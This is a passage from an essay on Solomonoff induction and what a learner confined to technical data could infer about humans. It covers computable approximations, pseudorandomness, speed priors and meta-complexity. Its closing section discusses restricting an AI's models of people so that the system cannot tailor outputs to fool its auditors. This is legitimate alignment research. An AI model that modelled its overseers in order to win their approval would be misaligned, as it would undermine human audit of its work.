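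Newton's law also says that apples attract each other, and titotal points out that a video of two falling apples seems to show otherwise. They accelerate downwards side by side and don't visibly approach each other. He calculates the attraction for two apples of 0.1 kilograms placed half a metre apart, but his acceleration is about ten times too small. It has the same digits as his force, so he probably forgot to divide by the mass. A corrected calculation, which ignores everything except the apples' own gravity, gives these figures:

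| Quantity | titotal's figure | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Force on each apple | 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons |
| Acceleration of each apple | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
| Distance each moves in 10 seconds | 0.1 nanometres | 1.3 nanometres |
| Time until they meet | 5 days | about 30 hours |

The correction doesn't affect his argument. Two apples fall a metre in less than half a second, and in that time each moves less than three trillionths of a metre towards the other. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the gravitational attraction between them. Averaging over many videos might not help, because air flowing around the apples could systematically draw them together. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, he needed very heavy balls, a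 delicate balance and a room sealed against draughts.

Similarly, an AI that sees only the shape of the blade of grass can't work out its weight or its stiffness. If both double, the blade bends exactly as before, so a picture can reveal only the ratio between them, however sharp it is.

A falling apple also fits many theories other than Newton's. titotal suggests that the camera might be on a steadily accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's theory requires an unseen object about $10^{25}$ times heavier than anything in the picture, which he considers a serious mark against it.

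A reasoner that considers worlds larger than the picture would not find a planet far-fetched, because Solomonoff's prior penalises long descriptions rather than large objects, and writing down $10^{25}$ takes only a few characters. The other theories remain a problem, though. If the spaceship and the planet produce the same frames, seeing those frames doesn't change the odds the prior set between them.

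### Considering a hypothesis and believing it

Yudkowsky's claim is true for the ideal inferrer before the first frame arrives, because general relativity is a computable hypothesis and so already has positive weight. The frames then eliminate worlds in which nothing looks like a falling apple, which increases general relativity's share of the remaining weight.

titotal acknowledges this sort of reading and sets it aside. A monkey at a typewriter could write down Newton's equation without having deduced anything, and he thinks what matters is whether the AI could use what it had learned. By that standard, he is right that three frames aren't enough. Observers distinguished Einstein's theory from Newton's by a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and by starlight that bends 1.75 arcseconds as it grazes the Sun. No webcam video of an apple shows anything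 comparable.

General relativity and Newton's theory predict practically the same frames, so the odds between them depend on the lengths of their programs. If the program for general relativity is 200 bits longer, the odds favor Newton's theory by $2^{200}$ to 1 after three frames, and by about the same after three thousand.

One reply is that the program for general relativity may not be much longer. The theory's central equation fits on one line, and it looks natural to anyone who already knows the geometry of curved spaces. But its symbols stand for a lot of mathematics, which the program has to include. The program also needs a method of solving the equation and turning it into probabilities for pixels. A very slow method would do, because running time doesn't affect the prior. Nobody has worked out the lengths of the two programs, and the comparison would depend partly on the reference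 machine.

A rule that things accelerate downwards at a constant rate also fits the frames as well as either theory, and it needs no planet. A defender of Yudkowsky can answer that the rule doesn't explain why there is an apple. A program built on it has to describe the apple, the light and the camera separately, whereas a program with the right laws of physics could produce a world in which apples grow and people build webcams. That program would then have to specify the camera's location in that world and the outcomes of a great many chance events. It isn't clear which program would be shorter for three frames. More varied data would favour the full laws, because the program has to state them only once.

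titotal has a surprise for readers who try to derive physics from the two pictures in his essay. The apple comes from a computer-generated video and the grass from a project in Blender, a 3D graphics program, and he reports that the code behind them contains neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity. He concludes that nobody could possibly derive general relativity from them. One of his readers adds that an AI might just as well be watching an animation that follows no physics at all.

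"Impossible" is slightly too strong, because the pictures could carry some evidence about the physical laws of the artists' world. The artists modelled the apple and the grass on real ones, and those laws must allow artists and computers to exist. But this evidence is much less direct than a measurement of gravity, and titotal is right that an AI in this position would have to take seriously the possibility that its whole world is a simple simulation.

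Yudkowsky and titotal nearly agree on the more modest claims. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a 2012 discussion post, includes a summary of the story in which one or two frames are enough to infer "principles on the order of Galilean gravity", such as constant acceleration. titotal accepts nearly as much for three frames. Yudkowsky claimed only that an AI would consider general relativity after watching an apple fall, and titotal's objections defeat the stronger claim that it would believe the theory.

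### A falling rock and the person who filmed it

In the comments under the story *That Alien Message*, a reader called Nick doubted that an AI could deduce human psychology from a video of a falling rock, because the video seemed as likely to come from any number of alien species as from humans.

Another reader, Marcello, replied that Nick wasn't being creative enough. He listed things the video might reveal, including the strength of gravity on the planet, the density of its air, the chemistry of the rock and the structure of the camera. The camera records light, which suggests that its makers rely on sight rather than sonar, and it records red, green and blue, which suggests what colours they can see. Marcello thought this would tell an AI a lot about human psychology.

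Some items on the list are harder to learn than they seem. A later commenter noted that storing a picture as three colour values discards most of the spectrum, which would have been the best guide to chemistry. The strength of gravity is also hard to work out from the motion alone, because the AI doesn't know the size of the rock or the frame rate. A scene a quarter of the size, filmed at twice the frame rate, would show the same motion on screen.

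Nick answered that even the full list would leave a wide range of psychologies open. Many different minds could evolve among air-breathing animals with three-colour vision on a planet of a given size, unless evolution tends strongly towards one kind of mind, which he gave a non-negligible probability. Nick's seems the better argument, because the colour channels are evidence about human eyes but much weaker evidence about whether people keep promises or how they react to flattery.

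The story fits Nick's view. Its scientists work out the senders' physics from the first few grids, but they only begin to reconstruct the senders' psychology millennia later, after the pictures have shown creatures making signs with their tentacles. The creatures are trying to teach the word "rock", and they do it so clumsily that the humans conclude the creatures aren't very bright.

Physical laws affect every frame of any real video, so almost any footage provides evidence about some of them, even if it can't distinguish Newton's theory from Einstein's. The psychology of whoever filmed a falling rock affects the video only through choices such as what to film, when to start and where to point the camera, because it has no effect on how the rock falls. The choices of the engineers who designed the camera also affect the video.

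Because the choices are the intermediate step, the data-processing inequality implies that the video can't reveal more about the person's psychology than the choices do. If the choices carry 5 bits of information about which of a million equally likely personalities the person has, any guess based on the video will be wrong at least 70% of the time. A better camera could add millions of bits about the surface of the rock without adding any about the person's personality.

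## Learners that only approximate the ideal

No program can carry out the ideal inferrer's calculations. Every computable predictor, including any system that engineers build, loses part of Solomonoff's guarantee, and how much it loses depends on how it falls short of the ideal.

### A sequence that defeats any given program

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against Carnap's programme of inductive logic by showing that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg condenses the proof to a few lines. It continues forever the construction used earlier to show that every predictor makes about K mistakes on some sequence. Each step adds a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. Because the predictor is a program, another program can carry out these steps, so the resulting sequence is computable. Yet the predictor never gives the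 correct symbol a probability above one half, so its total surprise grows by at least one bit per symbol.

The trick can work against M for only finitely many steps on a computable sequence. A sequence built to defeat M forever would be uncomputable, because M is uncomputable, so Solomonoff's theorem would not cover it.

Legg (2006) showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that the defeating sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and reversing each guess. A 10,000-bit predictor is therefore wrong at every step on some sequence with a complexity of roughly 10,000 bits. So a predictor that can learn all sequences of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n, even with unlimited time and data.

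Predictors only slightly longer than this do exist. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that go on printing forever. Legg's predictor has h built in. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel, waits until h of them have printed one symbol more than the data so far, and predicts the next symbol from the first one that matches the data. Storing h takes about n bits, plus a term that grows logarithmically with n. But Legg also proved that for any consistent formal system, there is a value of n beyond which nobody can prove within the system that a given program is such a predictor. He puts this value at around 1,000.

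These results concern predictors that must learn every sequence up to some complexity, so they don't show that any particular fact about humans is unlearnable. A very simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, if a sequence is a finite string followed by endless zeros, a predictor that always guesses 0 will be right about everything after the string, however complex the string is. Legg traces the hard cases to sequences that take an enormous amount of computation to produce.

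### One hypothesis or all of them

A computable predictor can still be an exact mixture if it considers fewer hypotheses. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, mixes all programs of a fixed length and limits each one to a fixed amount of time and memory. As with M, the mixture's total expected surprise exceeds that of any program in the class by at most that program's description length. This holds even if the inputs change, for example from photographs of animals outdoors to photographs of animals indoors.

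He proves a similar bound for a mixture over all possible settings of a neural network's weights. In this bound, the description length is the negative logarithm of the share of settings that make nearly the same predictions as a good setting. The bound also includes a small tolerance for each prediction.

The ideal inferrer does about as well as such mixtures, or better. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) show that, under some regularity conditions, M's total surprise exceeds that of any computable Bayesian model by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data.

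In practice, engineers train a network and keep one setting of its parameters. Poland and Hutter (2004), in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, studied predictors that use only the hypothesis that best combines a short description with a good fit to the data. They observe that much of machine learning works roughly this way. If the true environment has prior weight w, the mixture's total expected squared error is at most ln(1/w), but the bound for the single best hypothesis is of the order of 1/w. When w is $2^{-K}$, the bound is about K for the mixture and about $2^K$ for the single best hypothesis.

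The difference comes from how much a mistake eliminates. If every hypothesis makes a definite prediction, the mixture guesses wrong only when hypotheses with at least half the remaining weight predict the wrong symbol, and the mistake eliminates all of them. When a learner predicts with a single hypothesis, a mistake may eliminate only that hypothesis.

Poland and Hutter give an example in which N hypotheses start with equal weights. One predicts ones forever, and each of the others switches from ones to zeros at a different step. The true sequence is all ones. If N is $2^{20}$, or about a million, the mixture gives a zero a probability of about one in a million at the first step, and its surprise over the whole sequence is 20 bits. A predictor that follows one of the tied hypotheses might always pick the one that is about to switch. It would then be wrong more than a million times in a row,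 eliminating one hypothesis each time.

A less unlucky version compares the best explanation of a zero with the best explanation of a one. The two are equally good until only the true hypothesis is left, so this predictor puts the probability of a one at one half for a million steps.

*Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* stresses that the exponential limit is "no proof artifact" and advises choosing hypotheses and starting weights carefully. Poland and Hutter (2005) found in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* that the limit is sharp even when every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias. These are worst cases, though. When the data are independent draws from one source and the starting weights are reasonable, the single best hypothesis can converge about as fast as the mixture.

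### Networks that learn to imitate a mixture

A network with fixed weights counts as one hypothesis about its training data, but it can still behave like a mixture when it reads a new sequence. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*. At each training step, a randomly drawn task generates a sequence, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the network's surprise at the sequence. The network never receives the task's name, so the predictor with the lowest possible average surprise is a mixture of all the tasks, each weighted by how often it is drawn in training.

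A network that reached this minimum would make the same predictions as Bayes' rule. If the tasks were coins with different biases, it would give heads a higher probability after a run of mostly heads, without any change to its weights. Reaching the minimum requires a network with enough capacity and a training algorithm that finds the best weights.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, applied this idea to Solomonoff's mixture. They generated random programs for a small universal machine, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the outputs of up to 256 symbols. This procedure would produce the normalised version of M if data, capacity and running time were unlimited and training were perfect.

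Nobody can compute M, so the researchers compared the networks with a limit based on the lengths of the programs that had generated the sequences. All the networks did better than this limit, although the researchers call it rather loose. A stricter test used simpler random sources, in which each symbol depends only on a few symbols before it. An exact mixture can be computed for these sources, and the predictions of the largest transformer (the type of network behind current language models) matched it almost perfectly. But the transformers failed on sequences four times as long as those in training, where an older type of network, the LSTM, did better.

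A random program could in principle print the works of Shakespeare, but Grau-Moya and colleagues note that such a program is extremely unlikely to come up. They also note that their machine may give little weight to tasks that matter to humans. A network can therefore come close to a universal mixture on average with almost no training on anything specifically human.

Researchers disagree about how closely large language models resemble a Bayesian mixture. Genewein and colleagues regard these models as among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff induction so far, but they also report that other researchers found that leading models depart systematically from Bayesian behaviour. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that a model can predict better without getting closer to the mechanism that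 generated the data, and that a fair test would use sequences with similar statistics but different generating programs. In either case, a learner can have low average surprise and still predict very poorly in particular environments.

### How a tiny gap can allow a large error

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how poor those predictions can be. Write ξ for the ideal mixture and ρ for the network that imitates it. The *approximation gap* η is the number of bits by which the network's total surprise exceeds the mixture's, on average over sequences drawn from the mixture. If the environment μ has weight $w_\mu$ in the mixture, the network's total expected squared error in that environment, counted over all symbols, satisfies

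$$S(\mu,\rho)\;\le\;1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right).$$

With Solomonoff's weights, this bound is of the order of $K+\eta\,2^{K}$, where K is the complexity of μ. The first term is the ideal predictor's error bound, up to a constant factor, and the second is the extra error that imperfect imitation may cause.

The gap is divided by the weight because the gap is an average. Sequences from an environment with a weight of one in a million make up a millionth of that average. If the network's surprise on them is 1,000 bits too high, the average rises by only 0.001 bits.

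Leaving out constant factors, the two terms compare as follows:

| Complexity K of the environment | Ideal term, K | Extra term for η = 0.001 | Extra term for η = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 20 | about 1,000 | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | about $10^{12}$ | about $10^{9}$ |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about $10^{298}$ | about $10^{295}$ |

With a gap of 0.001, the extra term overtakes the ideal one at a complexity of about 14 bits. Making the gap a thousand times smaller raises that threshold by only about 10 bits. A gap of 0.001 is very small, because η measures surprise over a whole sequence. A network that is 0.001 bits worse than the mixture on each of 10,000 symbols has a gap of 10 bits.

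The squared error at one step can't exceed 2, so the total over a million symbols can't exceed two million. A limit above two million therefore gives no information, and the larger entries in the table are not realistic forecasts of error. For a gap of 0.001 and a million symbols, the limit passes two million at a complexity of about 31 bits.

### A predictor built to fail after a rare opening

Li and Teng also proved that the extra term is unavoidable by constructing predictors that are this bad. Their environment always prints the same sequence, and the ideal mixture gives the opening of that sequence probability q. The flawed predictor copies the mixture except during the N steps after this opening, when it gives each symbol a probability of one half as long as the sequence continues to match the environment's.

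Each altered prediction adds at most one bit of surprise and affects at most a fraction q of the sequences drawn from the mixture, so the approximation gap is at most qN bits. In the chosen environment, however, the opening always occurs, and each altered prediction adds one half to the squared error. If q is $2^{-20}$ and the permitted gap is 0.001 bits, N can be as large as 1,048, which adds 524 to the squared error.

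The error can reach the order of $\eta\,2^K$ only if the opening's probability is about as small as the environment's own weight. Li and Teng use environments that open with m ones, a zero and m bits without a pattern, then continue with zeros forever. Because the number of ones gives the opening's length, the mixture assigns the opening a probability of only about $2^{-K}$. Such an environment exists for every m, so the bound is tight, up to a constant factor, for infinitely many environments.

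The flawed predictor fails even though the opening contains all the evidence it needs. Similarly, a network could read a letter that identifies its author beyond doubt and still do badly at predicting the next letter that author writes.

### Why the average still looks good

These failures barely affect performance on environments drawn with the same weights as in training. On average over such environments, the network's total squared error exceeds the ideal mixture's by at most 0.69η.

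The proof uses the fact that the mean squared distance from a set of numbers to any point equals their mean squared distance to their own average, plus the squared distance from that average to the point. The mixture's prediction is the weighted average of the environments' predictions, so replacing the mixture with the network increases the average error only by the squared distance between their predictions. In the example above, an extra error of 524 in an environment with a weight of one in a million adds 0.0005 to the average, which is within the limit of 0.0007. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why models can do well on broad benchmarks and badly on rare tasks.

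A third theorem covers tests that use different weights from training. If no environment becomes more than C times as likely as it was in training, the average excess error is at most

$$0.69\left(\sqrt{\log_2 C}+\sqrt{C\eta}\right)^2,$$

which is of the order of log C + Cη. The comparison here is with the ideal mixture for the new weights.

This theorem applies to whole families of tasks. If a family makes up one thousandth of the training distribution and the test uses only that family, in its original proportions, then C is 1,000. With a gap of 0.001, the average excess error is at most about 12. For a family that makes up one millionth, the bound is about 900. Only the family's total weight matters, so training can cover a million rare human habits well on average if together they make up a thousandth of the data.

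Changing the reference machine also changes the weights. If K differs by at most c bits between two machines, C can be as large as $4^c$, which is about a million when c is only 10.

Engineers can protect a rare family by giving it more of the training data. If it gets a tenth, C is at most 10 for that family, and the limit falls to about 2.6. They can also train the network to minimise the average of the *squared* total surprise, which penalises rare but very large surprise more heavily. The extra term then grows like √(η/w), plus a term logarithmic in the length of the sequence, with the gap η now measured in the new objective. For a gap of 0.001 and a complexity of 50 bits, this reduces the extra term from about $10^{12}$ to about $10^6$.

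All these figures assume that the gap is finite, which a limited amount of training data can't ensure. In an example from Li and Teng, the true source is a fair coin, and the trainer has to choose between "always 0" and a coin that shows 1 a quarter of the time. If every toss in the training data is 0, the trainer picks "always 0", and the first 1 after that is infinitely surprising. This can happen with any finite number of tosses, so the expected gap is infinite. The average result for squared error still holds, with an extra term that shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows, though the rate can be very slow if some sequences are rare.

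### What this means for technical training data

The makers of a restricted system remove tasks about people from the training data, which is the opposite of protecting a rare family. The weight in Li and Teng's bound is then such a task's share of the training, which can be far below $2^{-K}$. A human habit with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million in Solomonoff's mixture, but it might have a weight of one in a trillion, or zero, in the mixture that a restricted system imitates.

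With a gap of 0.001, a weight of one in a trillion allows an extra error of about a billion, so for most purposes the system is no longer guaranteed to learn the habit quickly. At zero weight there is no guarantee at all. Genewein and colleagues point out that no prompt, however informative, can lead even an exact mixture to a task it doesn't include.

But a system without this guarantee may still learn about people. Li and Teng's lower bound applies to the worst predictor with a given gap, which they designed to fail after one particular opening. Ordinary training isn't designed to produce such a predictor, and a network may carry over what it learned from other tasks. A mixture that leaves out one human habit may still include a similar one, or a more general rule that covers both. Technical data are also unlikely to exclude human habits completely. If one training sequence in a thousand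 contains decisions by code reviewers, the limit of about 12 applies on average to that whole family of sequences.

Experiments on how well networks transfer what they have learned give mixed results. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that transformers trained only on the output of random programs did slightly better on algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, trained small transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images or sound and found that these models, unlike large foundation models, were generally poor at predicting kinds of data they had not seen in training. Genewein and colleagues report that large networks trained on text can compress other kinds of data at competitive rates.

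None of these experiments tested how well a model trained on technical data answers questions about people. They do suggest that model size matters, so if a small restricted system learned little about people, that would be weak evidence about a much larger one.

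## Short descriptions that take too long to compute

A network can fall short of the ideal inferrer even if its training is perfect, because it has only a limited number of steps to compute each prediction. Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's bound don't reflect this limit, because they depend on a program's length, which is the same whether the program finishes in a second or runs for longer than the age of the universe.

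### Data that only look random

A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that turns a short random key into a much longer string that looks random. Suppose the key has 256 bits, the generator's instructions take another 300, and the output is a million bits long. The output's complexity is then at most about 560 bits. The ideal inferrer at first treats the output as coin tosses, but within about 560 bits, the generator with the right key outweighs the coin-toss hypothesis, as the alternating rule did in the four-hypothesis example. From then on, the inferrer guesses almost every bit correctly.

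A learner with limited time has to search for the key, which it can do by trying one key after another if it knows the generator's design. Each bit of output rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so a little over 256 bits are enough to identify the right one. But there are $2^{256}$ keys, or about $10^{77}$. A computer that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about $4\times10^{51}$ years to try them all.

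Cryptographers call a generator secure if no feasible method can tell its output from coin tosses. A method is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length, and it fails to tell the two apart if its advantage over guessing shrinks faster than one over any such power. Equivalently, no feasible method predicts the next bit noticeably better than chance. If the generator in the example is secure, a feasible predictor gets about half a million bits wrong, while the ideal inferrer gets at most about 560 wrong. Secure generators exist if and only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptography depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved.

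Training on more output doesn't help. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) models trained networks as efficiently computable probability distributions. He proves that the one that best fits a secure generator's output, averaged over keys, is almost exactly that of fair coin flips. A network with one particular key stored in its weights could predict that key's output perfectly, but training would have to find the key.

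This matters for facts about people because a collection of technical files might include an encrypted copy of a company's staff records. Suppose the company used a secret key to start a generator, then flipped each bit of the records where the generator printed a 1. The ideal inferrer can try every key, keep the one that turns the file into readable text, and so recover nearly everything in the records. If the generator is secure, a feasible reader without the key cannot distinguish the file from random bits. The mutual information between the files and the staff is therefore an upper limit on what a feasible reader can learn, and the actual amount can be far lower.

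### A simple law with a long history

In that example, the right program runs quickly once somebody has found it, but a program containing the laws of physics could be short and still take too long to run. Hutter's rough estimate of its length was 16,000 bits, and in principle it could compute one state of the universe after another until people appeared. The ideal inferrer has unlimited computation, so it could run this program and work out, even before reading many files, what kinds of creatures these laws tend to produce and which of them write software. Picking out our own history would take extra bits to specify its accidents and our location.

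No physical computer could do this by direct simulation. A single cell contains trillions of atoms, and the most straightforward way to simulate even 300 quantum particles, each with two possible states, requires keeping track of $2^{300}$ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The computer scientist Charles Bennett introduced *logical depth* to describe objects that have short descriptions but take a long time to compute from them. The depth of a string is the running time of the fastest program that produces it, counting only programs at most a small margin, such as 20 bits, longer than the shortest one. The margin matters because a slightly longer program may be enormously faster.

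A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because the shortest program that prints them is little more than a copy of them. The generator's output is infeasible to predict, but it is shallow too, because a short program containing the key produces it quickly. A detailed record of life on Earth would be deep if no program of nearly minimal length could skip most of the computation that led to it.

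### Charging for time

Levin proposed a measure of complexity that counts running time as well as length. If program p prints x in t(p,x) steps, then

$$Kt(x)=\min_p\{|p|+\log_2 t(p,x)\},$$

where |p| is the program's length in bits. Doubling the running time adds only one bit, so the score can stay low for programs that nobody could run. A 1,000-bit program that runs for $2^{400}$ steps scores only 1,400. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber cites a physical limit of $10^{51}$ operations per second for each kilogram of computer. At that rate, all the ordinary matter in the observable universe, about $10^{53}$ kilograms, would take roughly 800 million years to finish.

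The logarithm makes more sense if we treat the score as a measure of search time. In phase i, Levin's search method runs every program p of up to i bits for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps, so shorter programs get more time. Each phase takes at most about $2^i$ steps in total. The method finds a string with a score of 1,400 in phase 1,400, so finding it from scratch takes up to about $2^{1400}$ steps, far more than running its program once. The generator's output has a score of about 590 if printing it takes a billion steps. That is low compared with a million coin tosses, which score about a million, but a blind search for the output could still take about $2^{590}$ steps, far too many to run.

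Schmidhuber's *speed prior* applies the same idea to probabilities. It gives less weight to slow programs as well as to long ones. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that, up to a constant factor, a program's contribution to it is $2^{-2|p|}/t(p,x)$. They also propose a variant that counts length only once:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)},$$

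where the sum covers every program whose output begins with x. The slow 1,000-bit program has a weight of $2^{-1000}$ in Solomonoff's mixture and $2^{-1400}$ in this variant. Compare it with a 1,300-bit program that prints the same string in $2^{40}$ steps. Solomonoff's mixture favours the slow program by a factor of $2^{300}$, while the variant favours the fast one by $2^{60}$. Schmidhuber's original still favours the slow one because it penalises the extra 300 bits twice.

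The variant keeps most of Solomonoff's guarantee when the true program is fast. Suppose the data come from a 1,000-bit program that takes $n^3$ steps to print n symbols. Its weight after n symbols is $2^{-1000}/n^3$, so the predictor's total surprise is at most $1{,}000+3\log_2 n$ bits. For a million symbols, this raises the bound from 1,000 wrong guesses to 1,060. Filan and colleagues prove more generally that the number of errors grows at most logarithmically if the data come from a deterministic program that runs in polynomial time.

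The predictor is still far too slow. The best known method for computing the variant takes doubly exponential time in general. Schmidhuber's version takes only polynomial time on a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time, but this bound holds only if the program is treated as fixed. The computation includes a search through other programs, so its running time grows exponentially with the length of the right program, which for the generator includes the key.

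A long running time makes a hypothesis harder to examine, but is not in itself a reason to think it false. Schmidhuber offers a reason to think slow worlds are less probable. He imagines a programmer with limited resources who computes all possible universes, so that a universe is less likely in proportion to the computation it requires. His argument depends largely on assuming this programmer. If it holds, the short program that he suspects behind apparently random events, such as the decay of a neutron, should also be fast. He suggests that nobody has looked for such a program systematically.

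### When fast prediction is possible

Complexity theorists have recently worked out what it would take to turn Solomonoff's method into a fast algorithm. The central quantity is $K^t(x)$, the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. *Meta-complexity* is the study of how hard it is to compute quantities like this one. In their survey of the field, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, present a theorem that assumes a fast randomised algorithm A which, for any string x of n bits and any time limit t, usually returns a number satisfying

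$$K(x)\;\le\;A(x,t)\;\le\;K^t(x)+O(\log n).$$

In other words, the algorithm can recognise a string that has a short, fast program, without necessarily finding the program.

Given such an algorithm, a fast universal predictor exists. Suppose an unknown source has a program of s bits, which may use randomness, runs for at most t steps and prints m blocks of n bits each. With probability at least 1 − δ, the predictor's probabilities for a randomly chosen block are within a distance ε of the true ones. The predictor's running time is polynomial in all these quantities, including t. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it needs about $n^2s/(\varepsilon^6\delta^5)$ blocks, while the ideal inferrer needs about $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$. For a 1,000-bit source that prints single bits, with ε and δ both at 0.1, these formulas give $10^{14}$ observations for the predictor and a million for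 the ideal inferrer.

The extra observations may not be necessary. *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025), which proved the theorem, also gives a version that needs only about $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ observations. Its running time is t raised to a power proportional to 1/δ, and it has to know the length of the sequence in advance. If δ is fixed, no method can reduce the number of observations by more than a constant factor, even with unlimited computation. Under the assumption, a learner with limited time can learn from almost as little data as one with unlimited time.

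A simple way to predict is to run random programs until one reproduces everything seen so far, then see what it prints next. The expected wait can double with each bit the program has to reproduce. Hirahara and Nanashima avoid this by giving the programs most of the past as input and requiring them to reproduce only a recent stretch. The search time then depends on how many bits a limit on the programs' running time adds to the description of that stretch. For a source with an s-bit program, those extra bits typically total no more than about s over the whole sequence, apart from a logarithmic allowance per stretch. Most stretches of a long sequence therefore have few extra bits.

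But the assumption is false if secure generators exist. Given the million bits from the generator and a suitable time limit, algorithm A would return a number not much above 560. Given a million coin tosses, it would almost always return nearly a million. A could therefore tell the two apart, which the generator's security rules out. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) proves a closely related result in the other direction, that one-way functions exist if computing $K^t$ is even mildly hard on average. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) establishes a similar barrier for quantum computers predicting quantum sources, under a related cryptographic assumption.

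Goldberg and colleagues see no contradiction with the success of machine learning, because their theorem is about predicting every source that has a short, fast program, while a practical system needs to predict only the sources it meets. For such cases, Hirahara and Nanashima prove a result without any unproven assumption. When predicting single bits to a fixed accuracy, a source is efficiently predictable exactly when an efficient method can compress its output piece by piece, using the earlier pieces to compress each new one. They also construct a single predictor that succeeds on every source that some efficient predictor can handle, but acknowledge that it may be too slow for practical use.

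None of this helps when the source itself is slow to compute. The fast predictor's running time is polynomial in t, so if simulating history takes $2^{400}$ steps, the theorem allows the predictor at least that many steps.

### How much structure a limited observer can find

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that depends on the observer's computing budget. For data X and a time limit T, consider every probabilistic model whose program runs within T steps. Let P* be the one that minimises

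$$|P|+\mathbf{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

the length of the model's program plus its expected surprise at the data. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data, which is the amount of structure that the observer can extract. The remaining surprise is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that looks random to this observer.

A secure generator's output has entropy close to its full length and epiplexity close to a small constant. K, $K^t$ and Levin's score would all be low for the same string, so this measure reflects much more closely how the string would look to a feasible learner.

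Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training networks. A rough estimate is the area between the curve of a network's prediction error during training and the error's final level, because a long, steady improvement suggests that the network is learning a lot of structure. They tested this on rows of 64 cells, each on or off, which a fixed rule updated 48 times. The network had to predict the final row from the first. It quickly learned to do this for a rule that produces simple repeating patterns, so the data contained little structure and little randomness. Under a chaotic rule it made no progress, so the data looked almost entirely random. Under a third rule, rule 54, it kept improving with more computation, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

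In real data, the researchers found the most structure in web text, less in chess games and least in small images, where over 99% of the information looked random. These figures don't show what the structure is about. A large collection of proofs could have high epiplexity even if none of it was about the people who wrote them.

Another of their experiments resembles inferring authors from their work. They trained networks on chess games, putting the final position after the moves in one format and before them in the other. Working out the position from the moves is straightforward, but working out the moves from the position requires reasoning backwards. With enough computation, the backward format produced higher epiplexity, and the resulting network was better at judging who was winning in new positions. But reasoning backwards can also take a great deal of computation. When the researchers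 hid some of the starting cells of a chaotic rule, the computation needed to reach the best possible predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

### Shortcuts through history

A learner without enough computation to simulate a process may still predict much of what it produces. Finzi and colleagues compared two ways of predicting rule 54. One network computed the intermediate rows, and with enough computation it apparently learned the short exact rule. With less computation, a network that predicted the final row directly did better. The researchers think this second network learned to recognise patterns that move across the row and learned what happens when they collide. Its description was longer than the exact rule but needed far less computation.

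Facts about people may allow similar shortcuts. If the times of software changes show a long gap every night, a capable reasoner could guess that the authors sleep without simulating the evolution of life. It could also work out from general principles that a builder with limited memory has reason to divide a large design into named parts, and that builders who work together need shared conventions and ways to catch one another's mistakes. This argument could take only a few pages, and technical files would offer plenty of chances to check it.

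Such arguments apply to many possible minds, so they are weaker evidence about what is peculiar to humans. A reasoner with files from only one species can't easily tell which habits all toolmakers share. It may be like someone forecasting a chaotic system, who can learn how often each kind of state occurs but can't predict the exact state on a given day.

If a generator is secure, no feasible method can predict its output. Learning about humans is different, because simulating history is only one way to do it. That simulation takes too much computation, but nobody has shown that the other methods are infeasible.

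The ideal inferrer's ability to run the simulation is less of an advantage for learning accidents of history than it might seem. It would still need a file to learn which of two notations people happened to adopt, and a limited reasoner could learn that from the same file.

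## What follows for a system kept to technical data

Solomonoff's theorem puts an upper limit on the errors an ideal learner can make, which is reassuring to anyone who wants a machine to learn. The makers of a restricted system want it to stay ignorant of people, so they need a lower limit on its errors about them.

### Two proposals for leaving people out

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant imagine using an AI system to design public transport for a new city. Engineers first run it on made-up cities and inspect the designs, which look reasonable and come with good arguments. A design that looks good is more likely to be good if the system has no model of the people inspecting it. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore want little mutual information between the system's outputs and the judgement of whoever audits them.

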